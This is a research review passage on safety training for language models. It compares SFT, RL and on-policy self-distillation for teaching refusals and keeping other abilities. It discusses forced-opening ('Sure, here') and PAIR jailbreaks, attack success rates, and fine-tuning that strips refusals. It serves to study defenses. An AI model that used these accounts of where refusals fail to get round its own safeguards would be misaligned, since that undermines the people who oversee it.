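The result doesn't contradict the preference experiments, because a negative gradient can help a model learn from stored answers without helping it retain its other abilities. It is still odd that 1–0 REINFORCE, which ignores wrong answers, behaves so much like GRPO, which makes them less likely.

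### Why negative weights can change so little

The two methods behave alike partly because of a property of the policy gradient. RL algorithms get their negative weights by subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward. If the model samples its answers from its current distribution, the baseline contributes this much to the average update:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

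The first step uses the fact that $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for any model parameters. Subtracting a baseline therefore gives bad answers negative weights without changing the average update.

For example, suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.2, gives a harmful answer with probability 0.7, and says something else with probability 0.1. A refusal earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.2.

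The model computes these probabilities from three scores, called logits, and a higher logit means a more likely answer. To make answer $k$ more likely, training raises its logit in proportion to $1-\pi_k$ and lowers each other answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability. The table lists the logits in the order refusal, harmful, other.

| Sampled answer | Probability | Change that makes it more likely | Weight, no baseline | Weight, baseline 0.2 |
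|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.2 | (0.8, −0.7, −0.1) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Harmful | 0.7 | (−0.2, 0.3, −0.1) | 0 | −0.2 |
| Other | 0.1 | (−0.2, −0.7, 0.9) | 0 | −0.2 |

Without a baseline, only refusals count, and the average update is

$$0.2 \times 1 \times (0.8, -0.7, -0.1) = (0.16, -0.14, -0.02)$$

With the baseline, all three answers contribute:

$$(0.128, -0.112, -0.016) + (0.028, -0.042, 0.014) + (0.004, 0.014, -0.018) = (0.16, -0.14, -0.02)$$

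The probability of the harmful answer falls just as much when training never penalizes it directly. Probabilities sum to one, so making refusals more likely makes other answers less likely. The harmful answer was the most likely of these, so its probability drops the most.

The example has only one possible refusal, so it can't show why the source of the answers matters. SFT on a written refusal would push the logits in the same direction as RL, and five times as hard. A real model can refuse in many ways. SFT makes the refusals in its training data more likely, while RL reinforces those the model already tends to write.

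In practice, the two updates can differ for at least three reasons.

The identity describes the average update, but a model learns from a limited number of sampled answers. In the example, a single sampled answer has an 80% chance of not being a refusal, and without a baseline the model then learns nothing from it. With the baseline, a harmful sample still changes the logits by (0.04, −0.06, 0.02). The baseline also makes individual updates less erratic, reducing the standard deviation of the change in the refusal logit from 0.32 to 0.24 for one sampled answer. Negative weights can therefore speed up learning even though they don't change its average direction.

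*Reused samples.* Suppose the model has improved to 0.5 for refusals, 0.4 for harmful answers and 0.1 for the rest, but is still training on answers it wrote before. The average update is now (0.10, −0.08, −0.02) without the baseline and (0.16, −0.14, −0.02) with it, so the negative weights affect the average update. Without the baseline, the push towards stored refusals fades as the model comes to match them. But when the positive and negative weights on a stored set cancel out, as they do here with the baseline, the push on the logits stays the same however rare harmful answers become.

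That may be why negative gradients helped methods that learn from stored answers so much in the preference experiments. It may also explain why Shenfeld and colleagues found that the most direct method, which raises the log-probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, was too unstable to use. They chose SimPO instead, whose sigmoid weakens the push once the gap between the two answers is wide. Some RL algorithms also have safeguards. PPO limits the influence of answers that have become too unlike what the model now writes, and Tajwar and colleagues found that it did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one.

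*Normalized advantages.* GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With large groups, the standard deviation in the example would be $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.4$, which makes the update 2.5 times as large without changing its direction. This factor is smallest for prompts the model refuses half the time and grows as refusals become very rare or very common. GRPO therefore weights prompts differently from 1–0 REINFORCE, so a difference in results between the two may not come from the negative weights.

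### Removing the penalty

The largest of these studies, *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), also includes safety tests. The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each run taught a model one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). For SFT, the much larger Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers and the researchers kept the correct ones.

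The researchers report the gain in accuracy on the task the model learned and the average drop on the other tasks. A negative drop means the model improved on them on average. The other tasks always included a mathematics test and two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. In these runs, GRPO had a KL penalty of 0.05, and REINFORCE had no baseline, which makes it much the same as 1–0 REINFORCE.

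| Model and task | SFT gain / drop | REINFORCE gain / drop | GRPO gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
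| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

SFT improved performance on IFEval more than GRPO did, but it made Llama lose more on the other tasks than it gained on IFEval. GRPO caused little forgetting even when the model learned a lot. It raised Llama's accuracy on Countdown by 60.4 points, more than twice as much as SFT did, without any drop on the other tasks. The researchers also tried SFT with a lower learning rate, which reduced forgetting, but the models then fell short on the new task even after ten passes through the data.

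Chen and colleagues conclude from the REINFORCE column that GRPO's advantage calculation affects how much a model learns but has little effect on how much it keeps. This fits the MMLU and Countdown results well. It fits the IFEval results less well, because REINFORCE forgot more than GRPO with both models while learning less. Something in GRPO's weighting, possibly the negative weights, may help there.

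They also ran GRPO without its KL penalty. The balance between gain and drop stayed about the same in every setting except Llama models on IFEval. In the table, that is also the only setting where GRPO caused more than a fraction of a point of forgetting even with the penalty. The other settings had almost no forgetting for a penalty to prevent, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit there.

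In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also removed the KL penalty, but in a harder setting. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, on seven question-answering tasks in a row, then tested it on all seven. GRPO averaged 60.0% with the penalty and 59.5% without it, while SFT averaged 54.0%.

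But removing the penalty made training unstable on the last three tasks, and the researchers had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times before it worked. The finished model was also worse on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. When it reasoned before answering, it scored 74.2, compared with 88.5 for the model trained with the penalty and 86.6 for the original. So although the penalty wasn't what protected the seven tasks, leaving it out caused problems that their average score didn't reflect.

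### How fresh the answers have to be

If a model's own answers protect it from forgetting, it should be enough to have it write answers once, keep the correct ones and run SFT on them. Chen and colleagues tried this and it mostly failed. When trained on MMLU, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after SFT on its own answers, 28.9 after SFT on the 70B model's answers, and 0.3 after GRPO. Across the two smallest models and three training tasks, SFT on the model's own answers caused less forgetting than SFT on the 70B model's answers in three cases and more in the other three. The drop after GRPO was never more than 1.6 points.

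Refreshing the answers worked much better. In a variant called Iterative-SFT, the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts and then trained on the correct ones. Two Qwen models trained this way on IFEval and MMLU forgot little or nothing by the time they matched SFT's accuracy on the new task.

The Iterative-SFT result is probably the best evidence that using the model's own answers matters in itself. Iterative-SFT has no KL penalty, gives no answer a negative weight and uses the same loss as SFT. The only ingredient it shares with GRPO is that the answers come from a model close to the current one. The result also fits Thinking Machines' explanation of why SFT on a model's own stored samples went badly.

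The answers can be slightly out of date, or even come from a different run. When Chen and colleagues used SFT to train a model on answers saved from a GRPO run, it learned slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot only slightly more. This may be because those answers change gradually over the run, starting from what the original model would have written.

The researchers use the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence to explain why the source of the answers matters. Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal model for the task. SFT on samples from $\pi^*$ minimises $\text{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, so the model has to cover everything the ideal model might write. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse, $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, so the model can do fairly well by producing only some of the good answers. Researchers call this mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution.

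That ought to make RL forget more, because a model that concentrates on a few good answers could easily abandon the others. Chen and colleagues simulated both objectives with bell curves to see when this happens. The ideal distribution had a large peak for old knowledge and a small one for the new task, and they measured how much of each peak the model covered.

When the model was a single bell curve on the old peak, it had to leave that peak to reach the new one. By the time it had gained 0.9 in coverage of the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its coverage of the old one with the SFT objective and 0.70 with the RL objective, so RL forgot slightly more. When the model started with two bell curves, one near the old peak and a smaller one some way from the new peak, the result reversed. The SFT objective took probability away from the old peak and lost 0.12 of its coverage, while the RL objective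 moved the smaller curve across and left the larger one almost untouched. But when the new peak was further away, RL began to forget as well.

If language models work in a similar way, RL protects old abilities when the model already does something close to the new task. A chat model learning to follow more precise instructions plausibly meets this condition, but it is less obvious that a model that has never refused anything meets it when learning to refuse.

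### A rival explanation

In the experiment with seven image tasks, Lai and colleagues found the same gap between SFT and RL. By the end of the sequence, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. They attribute the gap to a different cause, which is how strongly RL weights each update.

Their argument starts with a measure of how much an update $g$ disturbs old tasks:

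$$\mathcal{R}(g) = g^\top F\, g$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which is large for changes to the weights that strongly affect the model's answers on old tasks. For a single update, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{RL}})\big] = \text{Var}[r]\cdot\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{SFT}}) + \mathcal{E}$$

where $\text{Var}[r]$ is the variance of the reward over the model's own answers to a prompt and $\mathcal{E}$ is an error term that they expect to be small when the model is reasonably accurate. With rewards between 0 and 1, the variance is never more than 1/4. An RL update should therefore disturb old tasks at most about a quarter as much as an SFT update, and hardly at all when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

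Shenfeld and colleagues describe this account as an explanation based on learning from negative examples, while Chen and colleagues describe it as one based on a particular way of estimating the advantage, which is closer to the derivation. This difference affects what counts as evidence against the account. 1–0 REINFORCE shows that a model can retain its abilities without negative weights, but it gives wrong answers a weight of zero, so its updates are also smaller on average than those of SFT. In the example with three answers, the average squared weight is 1 for SFT, 0.2 for 1–0 REINFORCE and 0.16 with a baseline.

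There are better reasons to doubt the variance account. A smaller update disturbs the model less but also teaches it less, so if the model needs five times as many updates to learn the same thing, the total disturbance could be just as large. The derivation also assumes that the weight is the reward minus a baseline, but GRPO divides that difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. This brings the average squared weight back to about 1 on any prompt with mixed results, removing the scaling that is supposed to protect the model. A third algorithm in the same experiment, RLOO, skips the division. If the scaling protected the model, RLOO should have forgotten much less than GRPO, but RLOO lost 2.1 points and GRPO lost 2.3.

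The size of the gap between SFT and RL is also uncertain. Lai and colleagues ran each method once, with a learning rate ten times as high for SFT as for RL. SFT also learned some of the later tasks better. It scored 62.2% on questions about pathology images, compared with 41.3% for GRPO, so GRPO had changed less in at least one respect.

The two explanations have since moved closer together. In an appendix written after the other two papers appeared, Lai and colleagues agree that a model's own answers help, because they keep training within what the model can already do. They add that RL skips prompts from which the model can't yet learn, while SFT updates on every one. Iterative-SFT also caused very little forgetting, but it can't separate these two effects, because it uses the model's own answers and also skips prompts where none of them is correct. Running SFT on outside answers, but only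 for prompts that the model sometimes gets right, would help separate them.

### From remembering refusals to learning them

In all the forgetting experiments, the models learned chemistry, arithmetic or something else unrelated to safety, so the results are about retention. They include little evidence about whether models retain refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues and Lai and colleagues didn't test refusals. Chen and colleagues used two refusal tests, but published only the average drop over the five tasks the model wasn't being trained on. When they trained Llama on IFEval with GRPO, that average was 3.4 points, which could be a small loss on every task or a 17-point loss on one safety test and no change on the others.

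Large drops in safety scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that can no longer hold a conversation may do badly on a safety test even if training didn't specifically weaken its refusals. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 on ordinary chat prompts fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, while after GRPO it was 42.0%.

The preference experiments are closer in form to safety training, since developers often teach refusals with preference data. But Tajwar and colleagues rewarded generally good answers to ordinary instructions. They didn't train on harmful requests or test any jailbreaks.

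The findings about forgetting may also not carry over to learning new refusals. A model that retains its refusals while it learns chemistry could already refuse before that training, whereas a model learning to refuse a new kind of disguised request may almost never do so at first. If it refuses 1% of the time and writes eight answers per prompt, 92% of the groups of eight contain no refusal. The model then learns nothing from the prompt under GRPO or under SFT on its own good answers, but it does learn from SFT on a written refusal.

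## Learning to refuse from the model's own answers

Training on the model's own answers protected its existing abilities in the forgetting experiments. In safety training, it is supposed to teach the model what to do once its answer has started to go wrong. SFT on written refusals can't easily teach this, because a good refusal contains no mistakes to recover from.

Across several experiments from 2026, training a model on its own answers helped most when an attacker forced the opening of its answer. In one study, it also made refusals much more durable. It didn't reliably help against attacks that reword the request, and every study that attributes gains to training on the model's own answers also changed something else.

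### What SFT leaves uncorrected

Suppose developers train a model with SFT on refusals that all begin "I'm sorry". Afterwards, it begins its answers to a particular harmful request with "I'm sorry" 95% of the time and with "Sure, here" 5% of the time.

SFT makes the refusal's first token, "I'm", more likely after the request, which makes "Sure" less likely. It also makes each later token of the refusal more likely, given the tokens before it. But no written refusal starts with "Sure, here", so the loss doesn't cover what should follow that opening. In the model's earlier training, "Sure, here" usually led to a helpful answer, so if the model happens to sample "Sure", it can go on to comply with the request.

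The model trains on other people's text but has to continue its own, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives exposure bias as the reason for sampling from the student during safety training. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a student trained on its own samples gets corrections after openings that an SFT answer would never contain. The idea is older than language models. Kirkby and O'Neill (2026), in *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, link it to DAgger, a method for programs that learn by copying an expert. The learner acts for itself and the expert labels the situations it gets into, so small errors don't carry it into situations it has never practised.

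A model may also begin a refusal correctly, with an apology, and then provide the harmful information anyway. A dataset of clean refusals doesn't include responses like this either.

### Correcting each token

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model corrects the student's own answers token by token. In safety work, the teacher is often a frozen copy of the student that has been instructed to refuse, a setup called self-distillation. The student never sees this instruction, so it has to learn to refuse without it.

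Write $\pi_T$ for the teacher. If the teacher writes the answers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_T}\Big[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Apart from a constant, this is the average SFT loss on answers sampled from the teacher. The on-policy loss changes the author:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

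Training treats the sampled answer as fixed and changes only the student's next-token probabilities at each position in it. $D$ can be the forward KL divergence, which puts the teacher first, as in the off-policy loss, or the reverse KL divergence, which puts the student first.

The order affects how quickly a student learns something it almost never does. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, derive the effect of each version on the logits. At a given point in an answer, a training step changes the logit of token $v$ in proportion to

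$$\text{forward: } \pi_T(v)-\pi_\theta(v) \qquad\quad \text{reverse: } \pi_\theta(v)\Big[\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}+\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)\Big]$$

Both versions lower some tokens' logits and raise others. With forward KL, a token's logit falls whenever the student gives the token a higher probability than the teacher does.

Suppose the student has just written "Sure, here" and can either carry on or turn back and refuse. The teacher would turn back 90% of the time. The table shows how much each version raises the logit for turning back. The logit for carrying on falls by the same amount.

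| Student's chance of turning back | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.009 |

If the student almost never turns back, reverse KL gives a push about a hundred times weaker. Strauss and colleagues saw the same pattern in a programming task that required software interfaces released after the student model. The student learned the interfaces with forward KL but had difficulty with reverse KL. *PolicyAlign* still uses reverse KL for safety, arguing that the student needn't learn every answer the teacher might give, as long as it stops assigning probability to bad ones.

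Correction also works less well further into a bad answer. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) let a student begin answering harmful requests, then had a teacher that was instructed to refuse finish the answers. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher made the answer safe. After a long harmful opening, the teacher's probabilities may favour harmful text too, and training on them could do damage.

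In the reverse test, the student continued a safe opening written by the teacher. Longer safe openings made the student more likely to stay safe. This may be why SFT works as well as it does, since a model that starts a refusal will usually finish it.

About 8% of tokens accounted for more than 80% of the total divergence between teacher and student. Of those tokens, 71% were unrelated to safety and reflected differences in punctuation, common words or phrasing. Liu and colleagues cut the student's answers short and corrected only the safety-related tokens, about 2% of the total. The resulting models were safer and reasoned better than models trained with corrections on every token.

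### ThinkSafe: own refusals, written once

An approach that takes less compute is to have the model write its own refusals before training starts. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, did this with reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. They put a sentence before each harmful prompt saying that the prompt was harmful and instructing the model to refuse. The model answered harmless prompts as usual. They removed unsafe answers with a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, and ran SFT on the rest without the added sentence.

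The added sentence was essential. In a variant without it, the researchers sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time passes that filter only 3% of the time, so the training set was mostly prompts the model already handled well. They scored each model by averaging its rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks with its rate of refusals on a set of harmless questions, so lower is better. Qwen3-8B scored 19.6 before training, 21.3 after training without the sentence, and 4.5 after training with it. Keeping every safe answer would have been a fairer test, but the result shows that a model may learn little from refusals it already gives.

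Their argument for using the model's own answers concerns how far training has to move the model. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ answers a prompt safely, and let $\pi^+_{\text{ref}}$ be its distribution over safe answers only. For any other distribution $q$ over safe answers,

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log\alpha + \text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^+_{\text{ref}})$$

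The first term is the same whichever safe answers the model learns. The second term is zero only when the safe answers follow the model's own distribution, so answers from that distribution require the smallest change. ThinkSafe only approximates this on harmful prompts, because the added sentence changes which refusals the model writes.

Changing a model less doesn't necessarily make it safer. When the researchers had two small models write refusals for each other, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's safety average rose by 14.3 points after training on refusals from Qwen3-1.7B, but by only 8.0 points after training on its own. Reasoning got worse in every such swap, however, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning after training on DeepSeek's answers. In these experiments, a model's own answers mainly protected what it could already do, as in the forgetting experiments, although another model's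 answers could teach it more about refusing.

Lee and colleagues also compared ThinkSafe with two methods that sample new answers throughout training. They did this only on Qwen3-0.6B.

| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
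| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

GRPO trained on the model's own outputs and used negative gradients and a KL penalty, but it still produced a less safe model than SFT did. The most likely reason is that nothing in the training helped the model find refusals. GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt without the added sentence, and its reward came from the classifier's confidence that an answer was safe, plus a point for correct formatting.

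On-policy self-distillation is the closer comparison, because its teacher was also given the added sentence. Fresh sampling improved the safety average by less than a point and took twelve times as long. Changing the loss on harmless prompts to keep the model close to its starting point helped more. The researchers used one very small model and trained only a small set of added weights, but the experiment is a direct test of fresh sampling.

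### OPSA: corrections on fresh answers

A second group, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), made nearly the same comparison in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* and found a larger gain. In their method, OPSA, the student answers each prompt and a frozen copy of the starting model corrects every token, using an equal mix of forward and reverse KL. They compared OPSA with their own run of ThinkSafe on prompts from the same dataset, and trained all the weights in both cases.

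Their safety score is 100 minus the average of five error rates, three for harmful answers and two for over-refusal. The last two columns give the attack success rate (ASR) for two kinds of jailbreak. Each cell shows ThinkSafe's result first and OPSA's second.

| Model | Safety score | Reasoning | Forced opening, ASR | PAIR, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.7 / 88.2 | 44.3 / 48.0 | 5.7 / 2.3 | 25.8 / 33.8 |
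| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.9 / 92.9 | 67.8 / 72.0 | 3.8 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1 / 96.4 | 83.3 / 86.6 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 8.6 / 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 69.2 / 78.1 | 57.6 / 60.9 | 14.3 / 3.6 | 34.8 / 25.8 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 90.8 / 93.1 | 71.1 / 71.8 | 8.2 / 0.4 | 18.0 / 20.5 |

OPSA scored higher on both safety and reasoning for all five models, by an average of 4.00 and 3.04 points respectively. The researchers also varied the amount of training data for two models, and OPSA did better at every size from 10% to 100% of the prompts.

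It is less clear that fresh sampling caused the gain, because OPSA's teacher also had better instructions. On harmless prompts, it had a second instruction to answer helpfully and not to refuse. ThinkSafe has no such instruction. On Qwen3-0.6B, 3.3 of the 5.5 points gained came from refusing fewer harmless requests, which is what such an instruction should achieve. Across the five models the share was smaller, 1.2 of 4.0 points, and on Qwen3-1.7B over-refusal rose from 4.6% to 11.9%.

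The wording of the refusal instruction matters too. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidates and picked one that was especially good at turning unsafe answers into safe ones. Under it, the model's "only allowed action is to refuse", which is stricter than the original ThinkSafe instruction. When they trained Qwen3-0.6B with three different instructions and changed nothing else about the teacher, the average safety score ranged from 64 to 84, a spread nearly four times the gap between OPSA and ThinkSafe on that model.

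The loss also differs, because SFT uses only the token that appears in the stored answer, while OPSA compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. An experiment to isolate the effect of sampling would keep OPSA's teacher and loss but have the teacher write the answers. The direction of the KL divergence seems unimportant here. Forward KL, reverse KL and the mix of the two all gave Qwen3-0.6B a safety score between 88.2 and 88.8, although forward KL produced fewer harmful answers and more over-refusal than the mix.

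### Where the safety signal sits

Fu and colleagues also measured how much the teacher and student diverged at each token of Qwen3-0.6B's answers to 500 harmful requests. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and had faded after about 30. It was especially large on words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and on formatting marks that start a title.

After SFT, the model still differed from the teacher throughout the answer, including in those first tokens. SFT had suppressed several of the compliant openings but had suppressed the formatting marks less. After OPSA, the model matched the teacher much better. This closer match proves little, because OPSA trains the model to match this teacher and SFT doesn't, and a model can be safe without matching a particular teacher's probabilities. The concentration of differences in the first tokens is more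 informative, because the researchers measured it before any safety training.

If the first tokens matter most, on-policy correction should help when an attacker writes them. The forced-opening attack, usually called prefilling, tests this by making the model's reasoning start with a promise to provide clear instructions. OPSA had a lower ASR than ThinkSafe on every model, and no attempt succeeded on two of them. This is the best evidence that the mechanism works as described. However, SFT on the model's own refusals accounted for most of the reduction. On R1-Distill-1.5B, it cut the ASR from 53.2% to 14.3%, and OPSA brought it down to 3.6%. The test is also limited because the attack used a single fixed phrase.

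Under PAIR, the rewording attack, OPSA was worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. Against jailbreak templates written by people, OPSA did better on all three Qwen3 models, but on R1-Distill-8B the ASR rose from 10.8% to 20.9%.

This pattern may arise because sampling from the student exposes it to new openings of the *answer*, while the requests still come from the training set. A model that learns to recover from "Sure, here" on familiar requests gets no extra practice at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises. When Kim and colleagues compared GRPO with SFT, by contrast, RL's lead was largest under PAIR. If learning from the model's own answers had caused that lead, OPSA should have shown some of it too. The two studies used different models and attackers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the lead came from something else in Kim and colleagues' RL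 training, such as the reward.

### Refusals that survive maths training

The ThinkSafe and OPSA studies tested models straight after safety training. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of safety training last through later fine-tuning. They gave several student models safety training, fine-tuned each on grade-school maths problems and counted harmful answers again.

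Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting risky web pages as safer text, refusals or educational articles. It keeps its refusals well under later fine-tuning but is much weaker at general tasks. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same design. In the on-policy version, the student wrote the answers and the loss was reverse KL. In the off-policy version, the teacher wrote them and the loss was forward KL. Both versions also included ordinary SFT on chat and safety data so that the student could follow instructions.

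The table shows the average ASR on four sets of harmful requests.

| Model | ASR before maths | ASR after maths |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, after chat and safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student with ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Student, own answers, ordinary teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| Student, SafeLM's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student, own answers, SafeLM as teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% |

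The two students that learned from SafeLM started out almost equally safe. After the maths training, the one that had learned from SafeLM's answers did slightly worse than a student with ordinary safety training, while the one that had learned from its own answers did far better. A safety test run before the maths training would not have revealed this difference.

Sampling answers from the student helped only when the teacher's safety was durable. With a teacher that had only ordinary safety training, the on-policy student ended at 15.82%, the worst result in the table. This limits what we can conclude about RL, which usually has no such teacher.

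The change in KL order remains a possible explanation. The OPSA results suggest that it matters little, but those runs measured safety immediately after training. Shang and colleagues could have settled this by training a student on SafeLM's answers with reverse KL. They trained two larger Llama students on the students' own answers, but used a different divergence because those models split text into tokens differently from SafeLM. After maths training, the ASR was 11.57% for the 3-billion-parameter student and 11.86% for the 8-billion one, compared with 18.74% and 16.66% with ordinary safety training. So some benefit is possible without reverse KL, but these experiments had no off-policy student for comparison.

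To explain the gain in durability, the researchers looked at points where the original student would write a harmful word. On-policy training lowered the probability of those words much more than off-policy training did. However, they showed only five words and chose ones that the on-policy student and SafeLM both suppressed strongly, so the selection favours their explanation. In an example from partway through training, the student was asked for tools to scrape email addresses. It apologised, but then offered information about popular tools. By step 500 it refused without naming any. A student that learns only from clean refusals gets no correction at the point where it moves from apologising to offering help.

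The advantage shrank as the later fine-tuning became more harmful, so on-policy training gave the student some protection against accidental damage but little against deliberate attempts to remove its refusals. The researchers replaced part of the maths data with harmful questions and answers, and tested on a different set of harmful requests. With no harmful data, the on-policy student had an ASR of 21.4%, against 38.4% for the student with ordinary safety training. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%. At 20% and above, the two students were about the same, while SafeLM itself was still at 23.2%.

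### One grade per answer or one per token

If on-policy distillation does better than RL, its per-token feedback could be the reason. Kirkby and O'Neill, of the AI company Baseten, varied both the source of the answers and the kind of feedback. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on safety prompts about topics such as violence and privacy. They wanted it to learn a shortened version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, without showing the rules to the model itself.

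- In on-policy self-distillation, the model wrote the answers and a copy with the constitution in its prompt scored every token.
- In the off-policy version, the copy wrote the answers and the rest of the method stayed the same.
- In GRPO, the model wrote four answers per prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each of them as a whole.
- In iterative SFT, a judge criticised the answers over several rounds, and the model then trained on the improved versions.

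They tested the models on 50 nonsense questions from unrelated fields, where a good answer points out that the question makes no sense. Only on-policy self-distillation improved on the original model. GRPO, off-policy self-distillation and the on-policy form of iterative SFT matched the original model. The improved model still answered sensible versions of other questions from the same benchmark, so it hadn't learned to reject everything.

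The result suggests that a model needs both its own answers and detailed feedback on them, but it is weak evidence for a general rule. The study covers one small model and 50 questions, and it comes from a company reporting on its own methods. Spotting nonsense is also a different skill from refusing harmful requests. GRPO may also have failed for other reasons. Its grades came from a different model and were based on correctness and tone, so the feedback differed in content as well as detail.

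Per-answer feedback can also cause over-refusal. Strauss and colleagues ran on-policy distillation in two ways. In one, each token's update depended only on how the student and teacher differed at that token. In the other, they added up the differences over the whole answer. Their teacher, Qwen3-8B, refused 17.5% of a set of harmless requests. A Qwen3-1.7B student trained on the summed differences refused nearly every request in the set, while students trained token by token didn't have this problem.

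When feedback is a single total for the whole answer, the student learns to favor openings after which it and the teacher will agree, even if the teacher would rarely choose those openings. This probably favors refusals, because they are short and formulaic, while a long helpful answer gives the two more chances to differ. Per-token feedback avoids this bias. *SafeSteer* showed with four different models that it needn't pass on a teacher's own over-refusal either. GRPO shouldn't have this bias, because it doesn't reward agreement with a teacher.

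### The negative signal inside the correction

All these studies describe the on-policy ingredient as sampling, but the corrections also make some tokens less likely. In Kirkby and O'Neill's method, a token's weight is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. The average weight at each step is $-\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$, which is never positive, when the student writes the answer, and $+\text{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never negative, when the teacher writes it.

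On the student's own answers, the negative average has no effect by itself, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average policy gradient. But the differences between tokens still lower the probability of those the teacher scores lowest. On the teacher's answers, the positive average makes the teacher's text more likely, much as SFT would. So even in the comparison that looks cleanest, with the same teacher and the same formula, changing whose answers are used changes how training treats bad tokens.

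OPSA and the SafeLM experiments compare probabilities for many possible tokens at once, so they can make tokens less likely whether the teacher or the student writes the answer. But the writer determines which parts of an answer training can correct. If the teacher writes only refusals, training can make "Sure" less likely as a first word, but it never reaches the harmful instructions that would follow. Once a student has written "Sure, here", the next correction directly lowers the probability of the harmful continuation.

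The negative signal is harder to remove here than in the forgetting experiments, where SFT on refreshed correct answers worked well without negative weights. In safety training, keeping only the safe answers would discard most of those that began badly, so the model would get little practice at recovering. A better test would attach a written refusal to each of the model's own bad openings and run SFT on the refusal alone. The model would then learn from its own mistakes without being trained directly against the harmful continuation. If it resisted forced openings as well as OPSA did, exposure to those mistakes would be enough to explain the gain.

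## Pushing down harmful answers

On-policy correction gives a model practice with its own bad openings and also makes the harmful text that follows them less likely. Researchers can test the second effect separately by training a model against harmful answers from a fixed dataset. In the main experiment of this kind, the resulting models resisted far more jailbreaks than models trained only on written refusals. Other work suggests that much of this gain comes from learning to refuse after an answer has started badly, which SFT can also teach.

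### What a negative gradient does to a softmax

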